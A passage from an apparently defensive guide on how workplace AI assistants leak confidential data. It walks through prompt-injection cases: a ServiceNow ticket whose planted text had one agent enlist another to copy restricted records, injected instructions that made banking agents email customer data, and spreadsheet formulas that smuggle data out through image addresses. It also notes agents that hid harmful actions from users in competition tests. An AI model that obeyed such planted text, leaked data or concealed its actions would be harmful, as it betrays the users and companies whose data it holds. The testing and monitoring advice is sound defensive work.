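Restricting what the agent can read helps in every column, but it is the hardest of the three to set up because someone has to decide in advance which data each task needs.

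### A salary worked out from two averages

A human resources assistant may hold records of pay, sick leave, disciplinary findings and job applications. It receives text from applicants in CVs and forms, and from employees in requests and complaints. Many of the people with a motive to look for confidential data are colleagues, who already know the names, the teams and roughly who earns what, so they may need only one more figure.

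Suppose six people work in the parts supplier's design team. An employee asks the assistant for the team's average salary, and it answers 71,000. The employee then asks for the average without one colleague, perhaps on the pretext that this person works part of the time for another team. The assistant answers 68,000. Six salaries averaging 71,000 add up to 426,000, and five averaging 68,000 add up to 340,000. The colleague therefore earns the difference:

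6 × 71,000 − 5 × 68,000 = 86,000

A filter that checked one answer at a time would find nothing to block, as with the questions about the takeover target. More generally, if the average pay of n people is A and the average without one of them is B, that person earns nA − (n − 1)B.

Many companies refuse to give averages for very small groups. A minimum group size of five would stop the simplest version of the attack, in which someone on a two-person team doubles the average pay and subtracts their own. It would not help here, because both groups have at least five people.

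Rounding the averages gives little protection in a small group. If the assistant rounds to the nearest 1,000, each average could be wrong by up to 500. The errors grow when the employee multiplies the averages back into totals, and in the worst case they add up to (6 + 5) × 500 = 5,500. The employee can still work out that the colleague earns between 80,500 and 91,500, which is probably precise enough to be useful. In a group of 60, the same rounding would leave an uncertainty of 59,500 either way and make the answer nearly useless. Adding a random error to each average works similarly, as long as the assistant uses the same error each time the same question is asked. Otherwise the employee can repeat the question and average the errors out.

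The assistant could refuse any question about a group that differs by one person from a group it has already described. The model cannot apply this rule across separate conversations, so software outside it would have to keep a record of the questions. Even then, two employees could ask one question each and compare answers. An employee could also ask for the design team's average salary in February and again in March, after someone has joined. If nobody else's pay has changed, the two averages reveal the newcomer's salary, even though both questions name the same team.

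A company can prevent most leaks of payroll data by letting the assistant quote only averages that the personnel department has prepared, such as one figure per grade per year. Managers with a good reason to compare teams would then find the assistant less useful and would need another way to access the payroll data.

### ServiceNow: a ticket that borrowed an administrator's rights

An employee can also plant instructions where the assistant of a colleague with greater access will read them. Aaron Costello, then head of research on online business software at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on Now Assist, a live ServiceNow product in which agents process requests and tickets. AppOmni published the findings in November 2025.

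In AppOmni's account of the test, Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a second, restricted ticket into the first. An agent that could not do this itself was allowed to look for others that could. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent had no tool for reading or changing other records, so the system found another agent that did, and this second agent copied the restricted text into the user's ticket. The user then read it there.

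The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who starts the conversation, even when someone else wrote the text they are reading. Three default settings also helped: the language model supported searching for other agents, and the system put agents deployed in the same channel on one team and made them visible to one another. An administrator could have set up a harmless ticket-sorting agent without knowing that it could call on another agent that edits records.

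ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, more complex instructions made the AI give an ordinary user the administrator role or email record contents to an outside address.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Companies that dislike the behaviour therefore have to find the setting and change it themselves, rather than rely on the vendor to patch it for all customers as it would a flaw.

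AppOmni recommends requiring a person's approval before any tool edits records or sends email. An approval request might have led the administrator to ask why sorting a ticket involved copying another one. AppOmni also recommends putting agents on separate teams, so that the sorting agent cannot call a powerful one. Its third recommendation is monitoring, for which it sells a product.

Costello's test used IT tickets, not personnel records. But ServiceNow also sells software for handling personnel cases, and the mechanism does not depend on the ticket's subject. If a personnel officer's assistant could read disciplinary files and write to an employee's request, a similar request might extract one of those files. That would depend on the company's permissions and settings, and the published test does not cover it.

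### McHire: 64 million applications and an ordinary password

The largest data exposure linked to an HR chatbot occurred at McHire, a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, and did not involve prompt hacking. Applicants there talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai that collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test.

Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site for a few hours in June 2025 and published their findings on ian.sh in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed. The chatbot seemed able to give only prepared replies. They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff and tried "123456" as both the username and the password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant.

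The restaurant had no real applicants, so the researchers applied for one of its jobs and watched how the site fetched their application. The site identified it by a number, about 64,185,742. When they requested a slightly lower number, the site returned the details of a stranger who had applied to McDonald's. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference, in which a program returns any record a user requests without checking that the user is allowed to see it. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and a code that would have let the researchers log in as the applicant and read the chat.

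The incident exposed real people's records, although nobody has shown that a criminal took them. McDonald's said the researchers had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. The figure of 64 million seems to come from the numbering, so it probably counts applications, and some people will have applied more than once. The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the faults.

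Paradox.ai said the oversight was isolated and had not affected other customers. Krebs on Security (2025) questioned how isolated it was, citing other recent breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

Checking whether users were allowed to see the applications they requested would have prevented nearly all of the damage, and web programmers have known how to write such a check for decades. The chatbot, Olivia, had limited abilities and was probably the safest part of the system. If Paradox.ai had tested only whether Olivia could be talked into disclosing applications, Olivia would have passed, and anyone who guessed the password could still have read them.

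### A simulated bank and what its agent would email

Finance departments hold bank details, invoices, forecasts and unpublished results. Invoices from suppliers, the references customers write on their payments, and figures analysts import from websites could all carry instructions to an agent.

The most detailed measurements come from a laboratory test. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used the banking part of AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. The agent handled 16 tasks for an invented customer. During each task, it read text containing planted instructions to email some of the customer's data to an outsider. The researchers tested six models with four versions of the instructions, which asked for different combinations of data.

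Across the four versions, the attack success rate was about 20% for most models and 40% for Llama 4, the worst performer. These averages conceal very large differences between types of data:

| Data the instructions asked for | Attempts that leaked any of it | Attempts that leaked the password |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance and address | 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% for Llama 4 | Not requested |
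| Password only | 0% for every model except Llama 4 | 0% for every model except Llama 4 |
| Password and one other item | Higher than for the password alone in most models | 18.75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% for Llama 4, 0% for the others |
| Password and two other items | Also higher than for the password alone | Above 0% for four of the six models |

In a typical response to the mixed requests, the model disclosed the balance but declined to give the password, citing security reasons. It treated one item as secret but did not identify the whole request as an attack. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the caution about passwords to safety training. That training gives a finance department little reassurance, because its secrets are mostly ordinary numbers, such as profit forecasts, which look more like account balances than passwords.

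The password figures are less precise than they appear because they come from only 16 tasks, so 18.75% is three leaks and 12.5% is two. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked passwords when the instructions called for one other item but not when they called for two, a difference that may be due to chance.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. The most successful single version posed as an important message from the customer and addressed the model by name. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 12.69% of attempts when it named neither the customer nor the model, 16.79% when it named both correctly, and 11.1% when it got either name wrong. An attacker can easily learn a victim's name and has reason to use it, but the advantage is small. If the comparison covered all 64 combinations of task and data, four percentage points is about three attempts.

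The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks, making 48 in all, and GPT-4o leaked data in about 15% of attempts. It leaked more often when the customer asked about account information or security settings than when they asked for a transfer. Alizadeh and co-authors suggest that planted instructions work better when they resemble the real task. If an agent is already looking up personal details, the planted instructions only have to make it send them to one more place.

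Repeating the customer's request after every tool call reduced leaks to zero on the original 16 tasks, but was much less effective on the larger set of 48. Two other defences kept leaks near zero on the larger set. One was a classifier that looked for planted instructions, though it also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The other was a filter that gave the agent only the tools its task required. The filter probably worked because the data was leaked by email, and an agent that is only checking a balance doesn't need an email tool.

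All six models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to products on sale now. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew how the system retrieved its data, which most outsiders would not know. The difference between passwords and other personal data is more likely to still hold, since agents in the government tests of 2026 also recognised passwords more readily than other confidential details.

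### Spreadsheets that send out their own contents

Planted instructions can make a spreadsheet assistant leak data through formulas, a route that email assistants lack. A formula can load an image from a web address and build that address from the contents of other cells. An assistant that can write formulas can therefore send data out without using an obvious communication tool.

PromptArmor demonstrated this on several live products. In Claude for Excel, the instructions were in a reference dataset that the user had imported, such as a table an analyst might download to compare a company with its industry. According to PromptArmor's comparison of such assistants, the instructions led Claude to summarise the user's confidential financial model and insert a formula that put the summary into an image address. The spreadsheet program then requested the image from the attacker's server, which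 sent the summary there as part of the address.

The expense-management company Ramp had nearly the same flaw in its spreadsheet agent. According to PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, the agent could edit a sheet and insert such a formula without anyone's approval. PromptArmor reported the flaw in February 2026, and Ramp's security team said it had resolved the issue on 16 March.

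In May 2026, PromptArmor reported another case to OpenAI in which planted text made ChatGPT for Google Sheets send out whole workbooks. The assistant could run scripts with more privileges than OpenAI's documentation described, and one of them could also show the user a fake login window. PromptArmor published its findings after receiving only an automated reply, but OpenAI has since responded.

Blocking formulas that contact outside sites would have stopped the attacks on Claude and Ramp. Some finance teams use such formulas to fetch exchange rates or share prices, so they would need a list of approved sites, and such lists have shown weaknesses in Copilot and Agentforce. Asking the user to approve each edit protects less, because an assistant that builds a forecast may change hundreds of cells, and a formula that displays a small picture is easy to miss among them.

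A formula can also remain in the workbook after the conversation ends. If it refers to cells rather than to a fixed summary, it may send the new figures whenever someone updates the sheet. A company that finds such a formula should check every copy of the workbook, since deleting the chat or removing the assistant does not delete the formula.

### Why inside information is different

A leaked financial model harms the company that made it. If the company is publicly traded and the model contains unpublished results, the leak also harms people who buy or sell shares without knowing those results. This harm may occur even if only part of the model leaks or no attacker is involved.

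Suppose the parts supplier is listed and has published revenue of 310 million for the first nine months of its year. A warehouse manager asks the assistant whether the staff bonus will pay out. The bonus depends on annual revenue of 420 million, a target that every employee knows. The assistant replies that revenue reached 104% of the target. The manager can now work out the revenue of the last three months, which the company will not publish until next week:

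1.04 × 420 − 310 = 126.8 million

Rounding to a whole percentage leaves an error of at most 2.1 million either way. If analysts expect 115 million, the manager knows the company has done about 10% better. As with the payroll averages, the manager could reasonably see each figure, but here one of them was already public, so no log of the assistant's answers would contain both.

The manager did nothing wrong, but if they had planned to buy the supplier's shares that week, the assistant's answer would have made the purchase legally risky. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits people from trading on inside information if they know or ought to know that they hold it, however they obtained it. An employee who accidentally learns a colleague's salary faces no comparable restriction.

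The regulation also requires the company to keep a list of everyone with access to each piece of inside information, including when they obtained it. Who belongs on the list depends on the deal or set of results, so it may include a junior translator but not a senior manager. Ordinary permissions tend to follow departments and rank. An assistant that searches with those permissions can therefore reveal inside information to someone who isn't on the list, which will then be wrong until someone notices.

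A company may sometimes delay announcing a takeover or a bad quarter, but only while it can keep the matter confidential. If the information leaks, the company cannot replace it as it could a stolen password, and has to publish it as soon as possible, perhaps in the middle of a negotiation.

Unlike a home address, inside information is usually secret only for a limited time. Results stop being secret when the company publishes them, so it can block the assistant from them for a few weeks and lose relatively little. Deciding what to block is harder. In the example, removing the results file would not have helped, because the answer came from the bonus forecast. Sales dashboards, staffing plans and the tax department's estimates may reveal the same number, and the people who maintain them may not know that it is secret.

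## How to test for leaks and notice them in use

The parts supplier's assistant revealed unpublished revenue through a bonus forecast that nobody had marked as secret. A tester who tried only files labelled confidential would have missed it, so a test should begin with everything the assistant can reach. Testers should also use the assistant as staff do, with the same connections and settings, because the Singapore and Korean institutes got different results from the same models in different test software. If using live records is too risky, the company can test a copy of the system filled with invented ones.

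### List the data, the entrances and the exits

The data list includes every mailbox, folder, database and connected app that the assistant can search, and the people on whose behalf it can search them. The administrator should compile the list from the settings, because the assistant may describe its own access incorrectly.

The tester then lists every place where an outsider can write something the assistant might read. The supplier's list would probably include its shared mailboxes, the web form for complaints, applicants' CVs, calendar invitations and a folder it shares with Harlow. The list of ways data can leave should include the less obvious ones, such as saved files and calendar events.

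Assistants built from several agents have more places to check for leaked data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) identifies seven: the final answer, messages between agents, the details sent to a tool, whatever the tool returns, shared memory, logs and saved files. Several of these stay inside the company, but an engineer who can read the logs may not be allowed to read the payroll records copied into them.

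### Plant canary records

A canary record is a fake, uniquely marked record whose appearance in an output proves a leak. The idea is older than language models. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with formalising "honeytokens", which include fake accounts, files, database records and login details that no honest person has a reason to access.

The supplier might add an invented employee, Odile Brandreth, to a test copy of its payroll. The record could contain a random string of letters, a bank account number in a valid format, and a note that Brandreth will miss the spring stocktaking because of a knee operation. El Yagoubi and co-authors use the same three kinds of canary because each tests a different kind of detection. Software can search for the exact random string and for anything in the format of an account number. But if the assistant writes that a payroll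 colleague is having surgery in spring, only a reader who understands the sentence will notice the leak.

Most leaks in El Yagoubi and colleagues' test were paraphrases. Searching for exact markers found 8% of leaks, and adding a search for known formats raised the share to 18%. When they also had a language model look for paraphrases, they found 93.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. Exact searches might work better for a company whose secrets are mostly prices and account numbers, but it should still have a person or a model read a sample of the answers.

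Canaries in a live database can be mistaken for real records. Payroll staff have to know that Brandreth does not exist, or they may pay the salary, and reports should leave that salary out of averages. Any email address in the record should belong to a domain the company controls. The tester also has to write down who is entitled to see each canary, because it is not a leak when the assistant shows Brandreth's record to the payroll manager.

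### Ask as someone entitled and as someone who is not

Next, the tester asks for Brandreth's salary in exactly the same words from two accounts, first the payroll manager's and then a warehouse supervisor's. Only the account should change, because if the wording changed too, the tester could not tell which change caused a different answer.

Siu and colleagues built their pairs around four boundaries that most companies have: those between client projects, job roles, levels of seniority, and staff and outsiders. A pair passes only if the assistant gets both halves right, so an assistant that always answers or always refuses scores zero.

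| Entitled user | Unentitled user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the data | Is refused | Pass |
| Gets the data | Gets the data | Leak |
| Is refused | Is refused | Over-refusal |
| Is refused | Gets the data | Leak and over-refusal |

The company should report leaks and over-refusals separately for each kind of data, because a single combined score could hide a decline in one behind an improvement in the other. A tester should also check that any response counted as a refusal really is one. Siu and colleagues warn that a model can pass the refusal half of a test for a bad reason, such as falsely claiming to have carried out the request.

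### Vary the disguise, then repeat

After asking the plain question, the tester tries the supervisor's request with a false role, a deadline, claimed consent and a change of task. Some trials should spread the request over several messages, as in the multi-stage questioning that can identify a takeover target. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently for safety in single-message and multi-message tests. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

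To test for planted instructions, the tester puts an instruction in each entry point on the list, then asks the assistant an ordinary question that should lead it to read that text. A harmless instruction is enough, such as one to send a canary to an address the company owns.

Many rewordings of one trick add less than their number suggests. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that automatically generate planted instructions. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), one program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection and attacked it with methods it had not been trained on. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one.

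Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. He et al. attribute it partly to repetition. Once a program fools an agent with the message that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording that message. A buyer whose vendor boasts of surviving thousands of attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

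Each trial also needs repeating, because a model can give different answers to identical input, so one refusal is poor evidence that a disguise doesn't work. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that had already beaten a particular model. Many failed the next time, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

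Testing ten questions with two users, five wordings and ten repeats takes 1,000 conversations, so software has to run most of them. A person should still read every conversation that leaks data and some of those that don't.

### Read the tool calls

An assistant can send data out and then give an answer that shows no sign of it. Dziemian and co-authors tested this in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its answer.

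The participants beat every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its answer failed the concealment check. A company worried about theft should count all 16%, because the data has leaked whether or not the answer reveals it.

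The tester therefore has to inspect the answer and every tool call, including the call's address and full contents. For web requests, the best evidence is the log of a server the company controls. The tester should wait several minutes before recording a pass, because ReLeak's saved files sent data out after the conversation had ended.

Checking only the final answers would also have missed most of the leaks in AgentLeak. When several agents worked together, 27.2% of final answers disclosed protected data, but 68.9% of runs had a leak in the answer, the agents' messages or their shared memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that checking only answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the two rates, so it is a share of all runs. The missed runs are about 60% of those with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing between agents as a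 leak, which is stricter than many companies would be, and they tested models from 2024.

### What FrontierBreach measured

Published scores can help a company choose a model before it tests its own system. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, released in November 2026, covers models that companies can buy now. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a public collection of professional work, and added attacks modelled on those its researchers had found in real products. In one task, an agent must analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy.

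An attack succeeds if it achieves its objective, which may be data theft, ransomware (locking files and demanding payment) or unauthorised changes to a system. The percentages below therefore cover all of these attacks, not only leaks. A model that never emailed a confidential file could still score badly by running a malicious program. PromptArmor says it verifies success deterministically, so the same run always gets the same verdict.

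| Model | Attack success rate | Published 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The original 21 models, which did not include Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 34.9%. The range is more informative because companies use specific models. Switching from Grok 4.5 to one of the leading models would apparently stop most of these attacks.

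The smaller differences between models are less certain. Every published rate matches a whole number out of 210, which would fit 42 scenarios run five times each. If the five runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the last four add little information beyond the first, and the true margins of error could be about twice as wide as the published ones. The order of the top few models might then change with a different set of scenarios.

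PromptArmor sells security services and advertises the benchmark partly on its high success rates against leading models. It has an interest in finding attacks that work, so 34.9% is not an estimate of how often an attack on a typical company would succeed. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), published by another security vendor, Alice, reports that all eight models tested failed most of 147 workplace scenarios. Newer models may explain part of the gap between that result and FrontierBreach's best scores, but the choice of attacks probably explains much of it too.

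### What 200 clean trials prove

Suppose the supplier runs 200 trials and finds no leaks. The assistant may still leak, just too rarely for 200 trials to show it. If the true leak rate is p and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

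(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 200 trials, p is 3/200, or 1.5%. An assistant that handled 10,000 similar conversations a week could leak in up to 150 of them, and that rate would still be consistent with the clean test. The supplier would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the limit to 0.1%.

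Repeating questions is no substitute for asking new ones. If the 200 trials were 20 questions asked ten times each, and each question always gave the same result, the supplier would in effect have only 20 trials. The rule would then give a limit of 3/20, or 15%. Repeats are still useful for finding a question that leaks one time in ten, but they are little help with questions the tester never thought of.

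A related formula gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in n independent attempts:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% after ten attempts and passes 50% at the 29th. After 100 attempts, it is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. A rate that looks excellent can therefore be inadequate for a public chatbot, where strangers can try repeatedly.

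### Why real attempts are not independent

The 91% figure assumes that every attempt has the same 2.4% chance of success, which is rarely true. Gemini 4 Carbon's score would correspond to five successes in 210 runs. Those could come from five scenarios that each worked once, or from one that worked all five times.

The same average success rate of 2.4% per attempt across 42 scenarios can have very different consequences. If each scenario had a 2.4% chance per attempt, an attacker who tried every one 100 times would expect to succeed in about 38 of them. If one scenario always worked and the others never did, the attacker would succeed in only one, however many times they tried.

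Results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, fall between these extremes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five attacks on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. Starting from 57%, the formula predicts almost exactly 100% after 25 attempts. Repetition helped less than that because some attacks nearly always worked and others seldom did.

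Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to extrapolate. They let the chance of success vary between targets and estimate the variation from a small number of attempts at each. If S(n) is the share of targets beaten within n attempts, the share beaten within a larger number N is roughly:

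S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly the remaining targets fail as attempts increase. A small α means that many of them hardly ever fail. If 30% of a company's test cases leak within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.7 × 0.1^0.3, or about 65%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per target to predict the result for 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They studied jailbreaks, so a company would have to check how well the method fits its own leak data.

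They also found that an attack with a higher success rate on the first attempt can fall behind over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text started with a lower success rate than a more sophisticated one, but overtook it by the 15th attempt. A tester who tries each question only once might dismiss the attack that works better with repetition.

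None of these formulas accounts for an attacker who learns. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for the Claude model, using some tasks in a simulated office to develop them and others to test them. On the test tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The company should also hold back some of its own test questions, or its engineers may fix only the examples they have seen.

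Adapting an attack also helps against hardened agents. He and co-authors trained agents to resist planted instructions, and ready-made attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, according to Zorz. Programs that revised the attack text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. Those tasks were known weak spots, so adaptation may not account for all of the increase.

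An attacker can do much of this learning elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the others. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Someone could therefore practise for weeks on a rented model, then send the supplier a single email, and the supplier's logs would show only one attempt.

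A company can cut off repeated attempts by suspending an account after several suspicious requests. This is much easier with employees, who have one account each, than with anonymous visitors to a public bot. The tester should rerun the whole set of tests whenever the company changes the model, the system prompt or a connection, because an earlier clean result may no longer apply.

### What to log

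Once the assistant is in use, the company needs records from which it could reconstruct a leak. The text of the chat is not enough, since a planted instruction may appear only in a retrieved email and the stolen data only in a web address. For each conversation, the log should keep:

- the verified account, the time, and the versions of the model and system prompt;
- the user's messages and the assistant's answers, including any links or images hidden in the formatting;
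- every document or message the assistant retrieved, with its author and whether that person is an outsider;
- every tool call, with its full contents, its destination and any approval a person gave;
- changes to the assistant's memory, and files it created.

Such a log may well become the most sensitive file in the company, because it combines passages from payroll, contracts and private mail without the permissions that protected the originals. Few people should be able to read it, and the company has to decide how long to keep it. Deleting logs after a week limits the damage if someone steals them, but the company then can't investigate a leak it discovers after they are gone.

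Dziemian and colleagues consider the records of agents' actions too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. Software should therefore check them first for events that are rare in honest use, such as a tool call to an address the company has never contacted, or an outsider's email followed by a web request containing text from an internal file.

### Canary alarms

In live use, software can also search each answer and tool call for a canary record's marker and alert someone when it finds one. A match has fewer innocent explanations than most warning signs in a conversation log, because no real task needs a made-up record such as Odile Brandreth's salary.

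How often an alarm would catch a thief depends on how much they take. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for stolen login details that works for other records too. If there are m real records and k canaries, and the thief picks one at random, then

Pr(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the alarm misses a canary the thief has taken. With 45 real records, five canaries and a perfect alarm, the chance is 10%. A thief who takes ten records at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one canary, and a thief who takes all 50 is certain to. Canaries are thus good at catching bulk theft and poor at catching someone who wants one thing. An employee who asks only about a particular colleague's disciplinary hearing will never touch one.

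The formula also assumes that the thief can't tell the canaries from the real records. If Brandreth's record has no manager, start date or email history, a careful thief will leave it alone, and the chance of detection falls towards zero.

Another approach puts the marker inside real documents. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) adds random, meaningless strings to retrieved passages. A model answering an honest question should ignore them, but one that an attacker has tricked into copying its source text will probably copy the strings too. The method is based on the stack canary, a value that a program places in memory and checks for tampering. It can protect documents that have no fake equivalent, but a paraphrase would omit the strings.

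Alarms can fail without anyone noticing. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the canary checks in two tools, Vigil and Rebuff. These checks put a secret word, the canary, at the start of the system prompt and look for it in the output. With default settings, neither tool detected any of the successful attempts to extract the prompt. A company should test its own alarms from time to time by having a tester extract a canary in plain text, in translation and inside a web address, and should check that the alert reaches someone on duty.

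### The first hours after a suspected leak

If the alarm goes off because Brandreth's record has appeared in a web request to an unknown server, the administrator's first job is to switch off the tool or connection that made the request. If nobody can tell which one it was, the safest choice is to suspend the assistant. Deleting the conversation would be a mistake, since it destroys evidence and may leave the planted text in place.

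The administrator should then save the logs before they are automatically deleted, and keep a copy of the email or file that seems to have caused the request. Other employees may have received the same text, so someone has to search for it and remove it from everything the assistant can read. The assistant's memory, recent files and spreadsheet formulas need checking too.

Working out what the attacker obtained takes longer. Records of outgoing requests show which data certainly left. If those records are incomplete, the company has to treat everything the model had read in the affected conversations as possibly stolen. Asking the assistant what it disclosed is no substitute for the records. If the material included passwords or keys, the company should replace them immediately, even without proof that anyone has used them. If it included unpublished results, whoever handles stock market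 announcements needs to know the same day.

### The 72-hour notice

A leak of personal data may also start a legal deadline. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify its regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. This applies when the company is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A supplier that runs the assistant on the company's behalf must tell the company without undue delay.

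A breach does not require an attacker. The law's definition includes accidental disclosure through a failure of security, so an assistant that shows the warehouse supervisor a colleague's medical note could cause one. But the company does not have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This exception might cover a note shown briefly to one trustworthy colleague who reported it at once, but almost certainly not a file of applicants' addresses sent to an unknown server. The rule does not apply to a leaked price list with no personal data, though a contract with the customer may require the company to notify them.

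The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, which may be later than the breach itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first, but the company has to begin it promptly.

Because Brandreth is invented, Friday's alarm proves that the assistant sent something out, but not that any real person's data left. If the logs show at six o'clock on Friday that the same request contained real salaries, the company's 72 hours run until six on Monday. A company that left the logs unread until Monday would have trouble arguing that the 72 hours began only then.

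The notice must give a contact and describe the breach, the kinds of people and records affected with approximate numbers, the likely consequences, and what the company is doing about them. The company can send the details in stages if it does not have them all, and it must explain the delay if the notice is late. When the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the company to tell them without undue delay. The company must keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those it decides not to report.

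In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the regulator only when the risk is high. A company writing its response plan should check which version of the rules is in force and which other countries' laws apply to the people in its records.

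## Limiting what the assistant can retrieve

If an assistant never receives salary records, it cannot include real salaries in an outgoing request, however cleverly someone words the prompt. Limiting what the assistant can retrieve is therefore the most reliable way to reduce leaks, but it depends on permissions that are often wrong.

### A rule in the prompt and a check in code

The parts supplier could try to protect salaries by writing "do not reveal salaries" in the system prompt. But when a warehouse supervisor asks what a colleague earns, the search still passes the colleague's pay record to the model. The salary then stays private only if the model applies the rule, which it may not do if the supervisor invents a deadline or asks for a table.

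Alternatively, the supplier could add a few lines of ordinary code that run before the model. The code looks up which account has logged in, checks whether that account may open payroll records, and leaves those records out of the search if it may not. Even if the supervisor then persuaded the model to disclose salaries, it would have none to disclose.

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) describe filters on a model's input and output as probabilistic, meaning they work only some of the time. They argue that only a deterministic permission check, which always applies the same rule, can reliably keep data from people not entitled to it. They work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on their approach, but the argument does not depend on any particular product.

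The check loses this advantage if a language model makes the decision. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this on invented roles and documents and reached 85% accuracy, so about one decision in seven was wrong. The paper acknowledges that this is not yet good enough for companies to use. Ordinary code can contain mistakes too, but it usually repeats the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easier to find and fix.

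### The same question from three people

Suppose one of Tomas Reyes's colleagues, Reyes's manager and a payroll officer each ask the assistant what Reyes earns and when the company next reviews pay. The assistant gives the model the three most relevant passages it finds. The table shows the five best matches and who may read each one.

| Passage | Relevance | Colleague | Manager | Payroll officer |
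|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes's salary | 0.93 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reyes's bank account | 0.90 | No | No | Yes |
| Reyes's performance review | 0.88 | No | Yes | No |
| Pay-review timetable | 0.74 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay range for each grade | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software can pick the top three passages and then remove the forbidden ones, or it can search only the passages that the person may read. The model receives different text in each case:

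| Who asks | Filter after the search | Filter before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Nothing | Timetable, pay ranges |
| Manager | Salary, performance review | Salary, performance review, timetable |
| Payroll officer | Salary, bank account | Salary, bank account, timetable |

Both methods keep Reyes's salary from the colleague, but filtering after the search also loses the timetable, which all three people wanted and could have read. Filtering first is usually better. Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service for companies that build their own assistants, automatically adds a permission filter to each query. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, if the service cannot check the permissions, it returns an error rather than a partly filtered list.

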